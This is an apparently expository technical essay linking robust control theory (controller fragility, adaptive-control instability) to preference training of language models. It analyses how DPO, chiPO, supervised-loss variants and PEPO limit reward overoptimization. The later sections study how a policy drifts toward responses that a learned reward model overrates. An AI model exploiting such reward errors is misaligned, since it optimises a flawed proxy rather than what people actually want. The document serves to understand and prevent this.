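ν measures how well commands can steer the plant. It is the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian, a matrix that records how far commands of limited energy can move the state in each direction, so ν reflects how far they can move it in the hardest direction. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of ν using a plant with a position and a velocity. Commands change the velocity, and at each step the position changes by ρ times the velocity. Over two steps, ν is 0.38 if ρ = 1 but only 0.044 if ρ = 0.3, where commands hardly affect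 the position. As ρ rose from 0.3, the gap between the costs of the ordinary and robust controllers shrank steadily.

An upper bound cannot prove that hard-to-steer plants must lose more performance to robustness, so the evidence for this comes partly from such experiments. Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss of order σ_w²γ⁻⁴η², where η measures how strongly disturbances can push the plant while the ordinary regulator controls it. Plants that disturbances push easily therefore lose a lot of performance to robustness, and refining the proof cannot improve on the fourth power.

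Robustness can also reduce performance only slightly. On a linear model of a Boeing 747, the ordinary controller did best under purely random noise, and the adversarially robust one came close. When the average of the noise drifted slowly, or an adversary added to the noise, the robust controller did best of the four that Lee and colleagues compared. A follow-up, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), studies controllers that have only partial, noisy measurements, as in the LQG problem. In its simulations, difficulty in steering the state and difficulty in observing it compounded each other and increased the performance lost to robustness.

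### Errors in the controller itself

The sets described so far cover errors in the plant, but the theorems assume that the machine runs exactly the controller the designer calculated. In practice, computers round the coefficients and electronic components have tolerances. In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) presented examples of controllers, designed by four standard methods including H-infinity and μ, in which vanishingly small changes to the coefficients made the loop unstable.

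The designer in their first example wanted the loop to tolerate the largest possible increase in gain. With the resulting controller, the loop tolerated an increase by a factor of 3.5, but a decrease of 0.08% destabilised it.

In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä argued that engineers already knew about the problem, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that changing either the optimisation criterion or the way the controller was implemented would solve the problem. In their reply, Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point.

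Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, recalculated the examples in 2007 and found that some of the alarming figures came from how Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured fragility. They had treated the coefficients as one vector and divided the length of the smallest destabilising change by the length of that vector. One controller, for a magnetic suspension, has a coefficient of about 8 × 10¹⁷, which makes the vector so long that the tolerance appears to be only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³%. But the destabilising change altered the smallest coefficient by 80%, with almost no change to the others. If all coefficients may vary by the same percentage, this controller tolerates 6.58%.

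The controller in the first example was fragile. Its published coefficients contained an error, but even the corrected version tolerated coefficient changes of only 0.14%. Moreira and Basilio attribute this to the design criterion, because maximising the upper gain limit pushes the lower limit towards 1. They instead minimised the peak of the sensitivity |S|, which is also an H-infinity problem. The new controller tolerated gains from 0.75 to 1.50 and coefficient changes of 14.2%. No controller for this plant could achieve a much wider margin, because the sensitivity peak is always at least 3.

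The recalculation shows that H-infinity design does not generally produce fragile controllers, but it also confirms that the method does not rule them out. To prevent fragility, the designer has to choose a criterion that happens to protect the controller's coefficients or add errors in those coefficients to the uncertainty set, as later research on "non-fragile" design did.

### Stability proofs that excluded real plants

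An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains as it runs, using the difference between the plant's output and the desired one. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that such controllers remain stable even if the plant's parameters are unknown. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that all these proofs assume the designer knows the plant's *relative degree*, which determines how quickly the plant's response weakens at high frequencies and how far it lags behind the command there. Every physical plant has fast dynamics that the model omits, so in practice nobody knows this number.

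In their counterexample, the controller assumes a plant of the simple form 2/(s + 1), but the actual plant also contains the factor

229 / (s² + 30s + 229)

This factor makes almost no difference for slow signals, changing the size of the response by less than half a percent at one radian per second. But at 16.1 radians per second, the whole plant lags half a cycle behind the command. In simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, the loop became unstable when the command contained a sine wave at this frequency, but not when the sine wave was at 8 radians per second.

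A designer can keep dangerous frequencies out of the commands but not out of the disturbances. With a constant command and a disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output appeared to settle, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect.

The gains drift because the rule that adjusts them multiplies the output error by a measured signal and adds up the products over time. A sinusoidal disturbance enters both, and the product of two sine waves of the same frequency generally has a nonzero average, so the sum keeps growing. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure, which takes four times as long if the disturbance is half as large.

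Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should not rely on the published algorithms without a safeguard, such as a stable controller to switch to. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström suggested monitoring the signals and switching the adaptation off when they carry too little information, a rule he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data".

A proven remedy took much longer. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, says that obtaining useful stability margins for adaptive systems had been an open problem since the early 1980s. It offers a solution for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, gives a result for the same class of plants, using an algorithm that keeps the adjustable gains within fixed bounds.

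### Comparison with preference training

Tedrake suspects that machine learning will reinvent many of the tools of robust control. The theorems about preference optimization have a similar structure to those in robust control, and their parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Control engineering | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Error in the plant model | Error in the learned reward |
| Estimator, such as the Kalman filter | Reward model |
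| Set of possible blocks Δ | Uncertainty set of rewards or data distributions |
| Controller as built, with inexact coefficients | Policy that the training procedure actually produces |
| Higher cost when the model is right | Lower true reward when the learned reward is right |

The correspondence suggests checking two things in a preference theorem. First, a set that contains every reward within some distance of the learned one resembles a single large Δ. It may include rewards that no person could hold, and protecting against them reduces performance. Second, a set of rewards of any size does not include failures of the training procedure, just as a set of plants does not include rounding errors in the controller.

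A small error can make a feedback loop unstable, whereas in preference optimization it leads to a more gradual loss of reward. Suppose the learned reward is within 0.1 of the true reward for every response. The policy that maximises the learned reward then gets at most 0.2 less true reward than the best policy, because the learned reward may overrate the chosen policy's responses by 0.1 and underrate the best policy's by 0.1. Bode's integral describes linear feedback loops, so it gives no reason to expect that better answers to some prompts must lead to worse answers to others.

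Control engineers also have a better way of checking their assumptions. They can apply test signals to a machine and use its response to check whether the machine lies in the assumed set, as the X-29's engineers did when they measured its margins in flight. Nobody can measure the true reward r* this way. Researchers can only collect more human judgements, and if people consistently misjudge some kind of response, the new judgements will contain the same error.

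A worst-case assumption is easier to defend for rewards than for gusts of wind. Wind hits a controller's exact weak points only rarely and by chance, but preference training steers the policy towards the responses that the reward model overrates.

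## How pessimism limits overoptimization

Pessimistic methods guard against responses that the reward model overrates by scoring each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the comparison data. A policy that favors responses rare in the data scores badly, because the comparisons barely constrain those responses' true rewards. The designer needs to know how large the reward model's error could be for each response, but not which responses it overrates.

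### The argument in three steps

Let U be the set of all rewards that explain the observed labels about as well as the best-fitting one. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so it makes sense to measure a policy by its gain over the reference policy:

G_r(π) = J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref)

Here J_r(π) is the policy's average reward if r is the correct reward. Write G_min(π) for the smallest gain of π under any reward in U, and W(π), the width of U at π, for the difference between its largest and smallest gains. The pessimistic policy π̂ is the one with the largest G_min. If the true reward r* is in U, three inequalities hold for any comparator π*:

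1. G_r\*(π̂) ≥ G_min(π̂), because r* is one of the rewards over which G_min takes the minimum.
2. G_min(π̂) ≥ G_min(π\*), because no policy has a larger G_min than π̂.
3. G_min(π\*) ≥ G_r\*(π\*) − W(π\*), because the true gain of π* is at most its largest gain in U.

Together they give

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ W(π\*)

The bound depends on how uncertain the comparator's gain over the reference policy is given the data, not on how uncertain π̂'s gain is. If the comparator is the reference policy itself, this uncertainty is zero, because its gain over itself is zero under every reward. So π̂ is at least as good as the reference policy.

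Step 2 holds for any set U, but steps 1 and 3 require r* to be in U. Step 1 is more important because without it, the true gain of π̂ can be lower than its supposed worst case, and even the comparison with the reference policy fails.

Suppose the comparisons place the gain of a common response A between 0.1 and 0.3, and the gain of a rare response B between −0.2 and 1.8. A method that maximizes the midpoint of each range always answers B. The pessimistic policy always answers A and beats the reference policy by at least 0.1. If B's true gain is 1.8, the pessimistic policy gains up to 1.7 less than it would by answering B, which is still less than the width of B's range, 2. If people consistently misjudged A and its true gain is −0.3, then r* is outside U, and the pessimistic policy is worse than the reference even though its worst case within U was a gain of 0.1.

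### Building the set from comparisons

The simplest uncertainty set gives each response its own interval of possible rewards. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) let the reward of a response a differ from its estimate r̂(a) by up to κ(a), which is larger for responses that people have rarely compared. The worst-case reward of every response is then r̂ − κ. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight β follows the usual exponential formula with r̂ − κ in place of r̂, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(−κ/β) before rescaling. With β = 0.1, this factor divides a response's probability by 2.7 if κ = 0.1 and by 148 if κ = 0.5.

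Ahmed and colleagues prove that the intervals contain the true rewards with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. A small gridworld can meet this condition, and in one, their method earned an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO. A language model has far too many possible responses to meet it. In their test on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, they replaced κ with an ambiguity score computed from the model's probabilities, so the experiment does little to test the theorem.

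To say anything about responses that nobody has compared, a method has to assume that similar responses have similar rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, made this assumption in the first pessimistic guarantee for preference data. In their model the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(x, a) = θᵀφ(x, a), and the comparisons serve to estimate the weights θ. U is an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. It is narrow in directions along which the compared responses often differed and wide in the others. The smallest gain in U has an explicit formula:

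G_min(π) = (φ_π − v)ᵀθ̂ − f · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ_π − v)‖

φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, v is a reference vector, and Σ records how the compared responses differed. The radius f shrinks roughly like √(d/n) for n comparisons. The second term is the penalty for uncertainty, and half the width of U at π.

The vector v serves the same purpose as measuring gains over a reference policy. For example, if two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them provides information about the second weight but never the first, because their first features are equal. Without v, the penalty on each response would be practically unlimited. Setting v to the second response's feature vector cancels the first feature and keeps the penalty moderate.

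Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximises the learned reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for every n greater than 1. The pessimistic policy's loss on the same problem shrinks like 1/√n. They prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with comparable data.

The intervals of Ahmed and colleagues form a box around an ellipsoid of this kind. The corners of the box are rewards under which many estimates have their maximum error at once. The comparisons rule out these rewards, so using the box is overcautious in the same way as using a single large block Δ.

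### Coverage

Neural networks have no fixed list of features, so theorems about them usually measure the data by how often the reference policy gives the responses in question. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C^π = E_π[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)]

the average, over the policy's own responses, of how much more likely it makes them than the reference policy does. It is 1 for the reference policy itself. A policy that always gives a response that the reference policy gives half the time has a coefficient of 2. If the reference policy gives that response once in a thousand times, the coefficient is 1,000.

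The coefficient C^π limits how much reward errors can grow as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward differences on pairs of responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated gain of π is at most s·√C^π. With s = 0.05, this bound is 0.05 for the reference policy's responses and 1.6 for a policy with a coefficient of 1,000.

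Now consider a greedy policy π_g, which maximises the learned reward with no penalty. Its shortfall against a comparator π* is at most the sum of the possible errors for the two policies:

J(π\*) − J(π_g) ≤ s·√C^π\* + s·√C^π_g

The second term is a problem because nobody knows in advance which policy the optimisation will find, and the data may barely cover it. A guarantee must therefore assume that the data cover every policy in the class, which theorists call *all-policy* dependence. Pessimism removes the second term, so the bound depends only on how well the data cover the comparator. This *single-policy* dependence is the usual aim in the theory of learning from fixed data.

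### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Computing the worst case over a set of neural-network rewards is impractical. A penalty on the policy can have the same effect if it grows at least as fast as the possible error. For any β > 0,

s·√C^π ≤ β·C^π + s²/(4β)

so subtracting β·C^π from the learned gain gives a lower bound on the true gain, except for the fixed amount s²/(4β). Applying the three steps to the policy that maximises the learned gain minus β·C^π gives

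J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ s·√C\* + β·C\* + s²/(4β)

where C* is the coefficient of the comparator. A large β makes the policy too timid, which increases the second term, while a small β lets it exploit reward errors, which increases the third. The best choice, β = s/(2√C\*), gives a bound of 2s·√C\*. Apart from a constant shift and scale, C^π is the *chi-squared divergence* between π and π_ref, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

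The KL penalty in ordinary preference training grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the possible error grows with the ratio's square root. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores that response at 1 and everything else at 0. With a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the response 69% of the time. The KL divergence is only 5.7, but the coverage coefficient is about 4,700. With a combined chi-squared and KL penalty and the same β, the optimal policy gives the response 0.09% of the time.

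Huang and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). The combined penalty limits this factor to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 for the KL penalty and 11 for the combined penalty.

Raising β to about 0.42 would also lower the KL limit to 11, but the policy would then favor better responses less strongly when the reward model is right. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and the reward model correctly scores one of them half a point higher. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.42, the policy can choose the better response only 77% of the time, compared with 96% under the combined penalty with β = 0.1.

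### The χPO algorithm

Huang and colleagues build the combined penalty into DPO by changing one function. Let z = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x), with z₊ for the preferred response and z₋ for the rejected one. DPO compares β·log z₊ with β·log z₋. χPO instead uses the *link function*

φ(z) = z + log z

and minimises the average of

−log σ( clip[ β·φ(z₊) − β·φ(z₋) ] )

where clip limits the difference to the range from −2R to 2R.

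The derivation follows that of DPO. For the optimal policy under the combined penalty, r\*(x, a) equals β·φ(z) plus a term that cancels in comparisons. The z in the link function comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from the KL penalty. The logarithm is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can drive some probabilities to exactly zero, in which case the equation no longer holds. The logarithm's weight can be any positive number, however small.

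The proof uses two facts about the trained policy. First, β·φ(z) is an implicit reward model fitted to the comparisons, so it is accurate on responses from the reference policy. Second, the trained policy is the one that maximises this implicit reward minus the combined penalty. The argument of the previous subsection therefore applies, and an estimate of the error s completes the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all comparators at once and up to a constant factor,

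J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ V·e^(2R)·√(C\*·L/n) + β·C\* + V²·e^(4R)·L/(β·n)

L is the logarithm of the number of policies in the class divided by δ. V is the largest difference in implicit reward that any policy in the class assigns to two responses. The theorem depends on assumptions about the model class, the labels and where the responses come from.

If β is tuned to the comparator, all three terms shrink like √(C\*/n), but this tuning requires knowing C\* in advance. Setting β proportional to 1/√n avoids that requirement, but makes the bound proportional to C\*/√n, which is ten times worse when C\* is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that when a class of reward models generates the policies, some β achieves the better rate for every comparator, though they concede that it is unclear how to find that β from data.

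The constants are large. In the explicit version of the theorem, the first term has an additional factor of 32√2. With R = 1, V = 2, a class of only 1,000 policies, δ = 0.05 and a comparator with a coefficient of 2, the first term alone exceeds 1, the entire range of the reward, until n reaches about 9 million. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,900 comparisons. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the loss changes with data and coverage, but not as a numerical guarantee for a particular model.

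### An example in which no DPO setting works well

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The learner considers two possible reward functions, both of which give a₀ a score of ½. The first, which is the true one, gives a₁ a score of 1 and gives a₂ and a₃ a score of 0. The second gives a₂ a score of 1 and gives a₁ and a₃ a score of 0.

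With probability at least 6%, a₁ and a₂ never appear in the n comparisons. Both rewards then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. No method can find a₁ in this case, but a learner should still be able to do about as well as always answering a₀, which has a coefficient of only 2.

For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless response a₂ about 96% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.02. χPO fits the same wrong reward with the same β, but it gives a₂ only about 0.5% of the time and has an average true reward of about 0.50.

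DPO fails in this way whenever β is at most 1/(2·log n), which is 0.07 for n = 1,000. Larger values avoid this failure but can make DPO favour better responses too weakly. Huang and colleagues show this by adding a second prompt, on which one response is slightly better than the rest. With a large β, DPO doesn't favour that response strongly enough, and the loss is at least of order 1/log n. Halving a loss of this order requires squaring the number of comparisons, from 1,000 to a million, while χPO needs 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 to halve its loss.

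The example is limited evidence against DPO. The rare responses become rarer as n grows, so each n gives a different problem, and the example does not show a single problem on which DPO never improves. The failure also requires the learner to break a tie the wrong way. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) object in *Sail into the Headwind* that gradient-based training would not change the parameters of a response that never appears in the data. That is true if each response has its own parameter, but in a neural network all responses share parameters, so training on some of them changes the probabilities of others.

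Huang and colleagues point out that the example also reproduces a known oddity of DPO, in which the probability of a preferred response can fall during training along with that of the rejected one. Here a₀ falls below its original 50% because the probability moves to a₂, which does not appear in any comparison.

### The summarisation experiment

To test χPO on a real task, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1b, a language model with 1 billion parameters, to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries of 512 posts with reference summaries from the dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary, with standard errors over three runs.

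| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the first row, a standard setup for DPO, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training goes on too long or the penalty is too small, as the theory predicts. With β = 0.005, DPO's win rate collapsed while χPO's stayed above 50%. But χPO didn't eliminate overoptimization. With β = 0.05, its win rate fell by more than eight points between the first pass and the fourth.

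The algorithm in the experiment also differs from the one in the theorem. Because the probability ratios made training unstable, Huang and colleagues limited their size and replaced z in the link function with a power of z. They chose the power and the weight of the logarithm by a small search. Their list of settings suggests that most runs used the fourth root of z, which penalises large ratios less than z does. They state that a similar guarantee holds for these powers, with a slower rate, but do not write out the proof. They report no comparable search for DPO, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

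### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach a different algorithm from the same principle. Their starting point is a game in which an adversary chooses the reward. There is no fixed set U. The adversary may pick any reward in the class, but pays for a poor fit to the comparisons:

max over π, min over r of { η·[J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) − β·KL(π, π_ref)] + loss(r) }

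Here loss(r) is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and η sets the adversary's strength. The baseline policy π_base can be any policy the data cover, such as the distribution of preferred responses. The adversary chooses a reward that fits the labels reasonably well but makes π score poorly compared with the baseline.

As it stands, the game is hard to solve for a language model, so Liu and colleagues swap the order of the two choices. If the adversary picks r first, the best reply is the exponential formula from which DPO also starts. Substituting it leaves a loss that involves only the policy:

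DPO loss − η·β·E[log π(a₀|x)]

where a₀ is now a response from the baseline policy. The new term is ordinary supervised training on baseline responses. Because DPO's implicit reward rises with a response's probability, the adversary's preference for the baseline turns into a higher probability for the baseline's responses.

A small example from the paper shows what the supervised term does. Three responses, a, b and c, have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and a is preferred to b in the only comparison. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, no matter how the rest is divided between a and c, so a policy that gives c half the time is optimal for DPO. Adding the supervised term moves all the probability to a.

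For the original game, Liu and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks as 1/√n and depends only on how well the data cover the comparator. Their coverage coefficient compares the reward error at the comparator with the error on the data, and it can be much smaller than a probability ratio if the reward class generalises well. If the comparisons come from the reference policy and this policy is also the baseline, the coefficient is at most √C\*. The bound uses the square of the coefficient, so it scales no worse than C\*/√n, the rate that χPO achieves without tuning β to a comparator.

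The bound carries over to the practical algorithm only if swapping the order of maximization and minimization changes nothing. That requires a condition close to convexity. For any two rewards in the class, the class must contain a third that serves the adversary at least as well as their average under every policy. Linear rewards meet this condition, but neural networks in general do not.

Huang and colleagues use the same construction as for DPO to show that the condition matters. When the policy is chosen first, it must account for both candidate rewards, and a₂ looks bad because it is worthless under one of them. When the adversary chooses a reward first, the policy is optimized for that reward alone. The supervised term doesn't help because the two candidate policies give the same probabilities to the responses in the data, so DPO with the supervised loss has the same lower bounds as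 DPO alone.

In practice the supervised term brought small improvements. Liu and colleagues trained two models of around 7 billion parameters with both their method and DPO, then had GPT-4 compare the answers to 150 prompts for each model. Their method beat DPO in 56% of cases on one model and 54% on the other. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, their method's length-corrected scores were 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% for the first model and 15.5% against 15.4% for the second. During training, the probability of preferred responses stayed notably higher than with DPO, which fits the theory better than the win rates do.

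### The policies that the data cover

These theorems guarantee that the trained policy competes with the best policy the data cover, but not that training will find a better policy outside that coverage.

This is a real restriction for language models because the probability ratio in C^π applies to the whole response, and it is the product of the ratios for each token (a word or part of a word). If a comparator makes each token in its 200-token responses 5% more likely than the reference policy does, its coefficient is about 17,000. For a reward between 0 and 1, the bound 2s·√C\* then exceeds the reward's whole range unless s is below 0.004. Some useful comparators are much closer to the reference policy. For example, a policy that draws 100 responses from the reference policy and keeps the truly best one has a coefficient of about 50.

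Coverage also depends on which model generated the responses. The theorem for χPO assumes that the reference policy generated them, but developers often train on existing comparisons of other models' responses. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the protection can then disappear. Their first example has three responses. The best one is common in the data, while a poor one appears in a single comparison, which it may win by luck because labels are partly random. As a result, with a probability of at least 10%, both DPO and χPO (with β up to ⅓) fall more than 0.15 short of the best policy in the class, however large the dataset.

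In the second example, the starting model is already the best in its class, but its best response is rare in the data and loses by chance. DPO, DPO with the supervised loss, and χPO with β up to 1 all make the model worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. This doesn't contradict the three-step argument, because a policy that maximised its smallest gain over the reference policy would be no worse than the reference policy, wherever the comparisons came from, as long as r* was in U. The practical algorithms replace that calculation with a penalty or a supervised loss, and neither measures the uncertainty correctly when another model supplied the data.

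Rashidinejad and Tian propose a method called POWER, whose guarantee depends on coverage by the data rather than by the initial model. Such a guarantee doesn't protect a good initial model that the data cover poorly, so they add a second technique that gradually adjusts the labels of untrustworthy comparisons to reduce their influence on training.

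## What the pessimistic theorems assume about models, data and training

Rashidinejad and Tian's examples violate the χPO theorem's assumption that the reference policy generated the responses. The theorem also requires a class of policies that contains the ideal one, rewards within a known range, a well-chosen penalty weight and a training run that reaches the exact optimum. No large language model meets all these conditions. Small violations of some conditions barely weaken the guarantee, but violating others removes most of it.

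### Realizability

Realizability means that the class of policies under training contains the ideal policy, which for χPO maximises the true reward minus the combined penalty. The class is one network architecture with every possible setting of its weights, so some setting would have to give exactly the right probability to every response to every prompt. Each policy also defines an implicit reward, so the same setting would have to reproduce every true reward difference.

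Large networks are flexible, but developers often train only a small part of them. Barla and colleagues, for example, trained low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices that make up 0.5% to 1.5% of a model's parameters. The policy class then contains only the policies that the adapters can produce.

Part of the proof holds without realizability. Any policy maximises its own implicit reward minus the penalty, so the pessimism argument still applies, and the bound depends on s, the error of that implicit reward on the reference policy's responses. As data accumulate, s shrinks to zero if the class contains the ideal policy and levels off above zero if it doesn't. If the best network in the class has s = 0.05, the bound for a comparator with a coverage coefficient of 10 never falls below about 2 × 0.05 × √10 = 0.32, however many comparisons people provide. The LQG learner with one wrong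 entry in its model had the same kind of floor.

### Why the supervised loss needs a convex class

Liu and colleagues' guarantee for DPO with a supervised loss also assumes that the class of rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. In the practical algorithm, the adversary picks a reward before the policy is chosen rather than after, and convexity ensures that the guarantee still holds.

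The four-response example of Huang and colleagues shows the effect of a missing average. Its two candidate rewards give the common response a₀ the same value, but the best response is the rare a₁ under one and the rare a₂ under the other. The data may not distinguish the two rewards. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05 again, the adversary picks the reward under which the best policy gains least over the reference policy, after the KL penalty.

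Suppose the class also contained the average of the two candidates, which gives a₀, a₁ and a₂ a score of ½ each. The best policy would gain only 0.21 under the average, compared with 0.37 under either candidate, so the adversary would choose the average. The resulting policy would answer a₀ 99.8% of the time and have a true reward of 0.50. Without the average, the two candidates are tied, the supervised loss can't break the tie, and the wrong choice leads to the same failure as plain DPO, with a true reward of 0.02.

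Huang and colleagues found this result surprising. A related method has a guarantee that does not require convexity. It collects new comparisons during training and subtracts the supervised term instead of adding it.

The example is extreme because a class of two rewards contains no mixtures, while a large network can approximate many. The proven loss also depends on β. For β up to 1/(2·log n), it is at least 1/16 with probability at least 6%. For larger β, the proof guarantees a loss of only about 0.006 at n = 1,000. The counterexample therefore rules out a general theorem for DPO with the supervised loss, but we can infer little from it about how that method performs on an ordinary language model.

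### Bounded rewards

The χPO theorem assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and R. The Bradley–Terry formula constrains R because it ties reward differences to how often people choose one response over another. If R = 1, people would choose the best possible response over the worst only 73% of the time, but they surely choose a correct answer over gibberish more often than that. If R = 5, the figure is 99.3%, which is more plausible.

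Rewards are harder to learn when their range is wide. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose a response that leads by four points 98.2% of the time and one that leads by five points 99.3% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two leads apart. This difficulty produces the factor e^(2R) in the bound. Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the model and note that all earlier bounds of this kind have it.

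The theorem also assumes a limit V on how far any policy's implicit rewards for two responses can differ. Long responses can easily exceed a modest limit. For example, raising the probability of each of 200 tokens by 5% produces an implicit reward of about 1,700 when β = 0.1.

In principle, one can set V = 2R by removing every policy that exceeds this limit. Huang and colleagues say this may be difficult in practice, which is why χPO clips the reward differences in its loss. Clipping acts only on responses in the data, so it does not enforce the limit for other responses. Huang and colleagues also analyse a version that trains a separate reward model, and the bound for that version does not contain V.

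### How many comparisons the bound requires

Theorists usually state such bounds up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and β has its best value, the number of comparisons that guarantees an error of at most ε is

n = V² · e^(4R) · C\* · log(|Π|/δ) / ε²

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The table evaluates the formula for a narrow and a wide range of rewards.

| | Narrow range | Wide range |
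|---|---|---|
| Reward range R | 1 | 5 |
| Implicit reward limit V | 2 | 10 |
| Coverage coefficient C\* | 10 | 10 |
| Policies in the class | 10 million | 10 million |
| Failure probability δ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Allowed error ε | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Comparisons needed | 4.2 million | 3.7 × 10¹³ |

The allowed error is a tenth of the reward range in both columns. The number of comparisons grows about nine-million-fold, entirely because of the factor e^(4R).

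Even the smaller figure, 4.2 million, is optimistic, because including the theorem's explicit constant raises it to about 8.5 billion. Ten million policies is also a tiny class. Numbering them takes 24 bits, the size of one and a half 16-bit weights. Counting every setting of a billion such weights would raise the logarithm from 19 to about 11 billion, and the narrow-range figure from 4.2 million to 2.4 × 10¹⁵, before the explicit constant is included. That count is crude, because many settings produce nearly the same policy, and a finer measure of complexity would give a smaller number.

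In the narrow case, the 92,900 comparisons in the summarisation experiment would guarantee an error of at most 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives a sufficient number of comparisons, not a necessary one, so the trained model may still have been good, even though the theorem can't guarantee it.

### A penalty tuned to unknown coverage

The figures in the table assume the best β for the comparator, but choosing it requires knowing the comparator's coverage, which nobody knows in advance. Without that knowledge, the narrow case needs 42 million comparisons instead of 4.2 million.

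A bad guess at β can loosen the bound further. With s = 0.05 and C\* = 10, the bound from the pessimism argument is 0.32 at the ideal β of about 0.008. If β is ten times too large or too small, the bound rises to 0.96, nearly the entire range of a reward between 0 and 1.

Developers can instead train several models with different values of β and compare their win rates. That may work well, but it uses additional judgements that the theorem does not count.

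### Responses from other companies' models

χPO's penalty measures uncertainty correctly only if the reference policy generated the data. Barla and colleagues point out that developers often train on responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they can't obtain. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. For each prompt, GPT-4 scored four responses. The version that Barla and colleagues used pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three. Such pairs are not independent draws from any single policy, let alone from the model under training.

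To isolate the problem, Barla and colleagues simulated one prompt with three answers. The best answer had an average reward of 1.5, against 1 for the others, and made up 93% of the data. χPO did better than DPO when the reference policy matched the data, but it failed when the reference policy gave the best answer only once in 4,000 times. The data covered that answer almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 1.08, but χPO in effect used the reference policy's coefficient of 4,000.

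More data would not have solved this. At the simulation's β of 0.001, the optimal policy under χPO's penalty would give the best answer only about 12% of the time, even with perfect knowledge of the average rewards. DPO also failed in this simulation, but because it overrated the two answers that were rare in the data.

### PEPO: an ensemble in place of the reference policy

Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) for data of unknown origin. It measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several policies instead of by the probability ratio. PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each. To produce an answer, it puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales these minimums to add up to one. The policies largely agree on responses that are common in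 the data, so taking the minimum changes little, but their estimates scatter on rare responses, which makes the minimum low.

Each policy must also underestimate both the chance that a beats b and the chance that b beats a. The two estimates can't both be too low if they must add up to one, so PEPO's preference model also allows ties. In the theoretical version, each policy's estimates include two imaginary ties for every pair. If a beat b in three comparisons out of four, the estimates are 3/6 for a and 1/6 for b, which leaves 2/6 for a tie.

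The probability that all L policies overestimate a given response's chance of winning is at most e^(−2L/7). The theorem therefore requires

L ≥ (7/2) · log(|X|·|A|²/δ)

where |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible responses. With that many policies, the gap in penalised reward shrinks like √(C\*/n). Here C\* measures coverage by the actual data, and the developer needs to know neither C\* nor the policy that generated the responses. Under a strong KL penalty, the gap can shrink as fast as 1/n.

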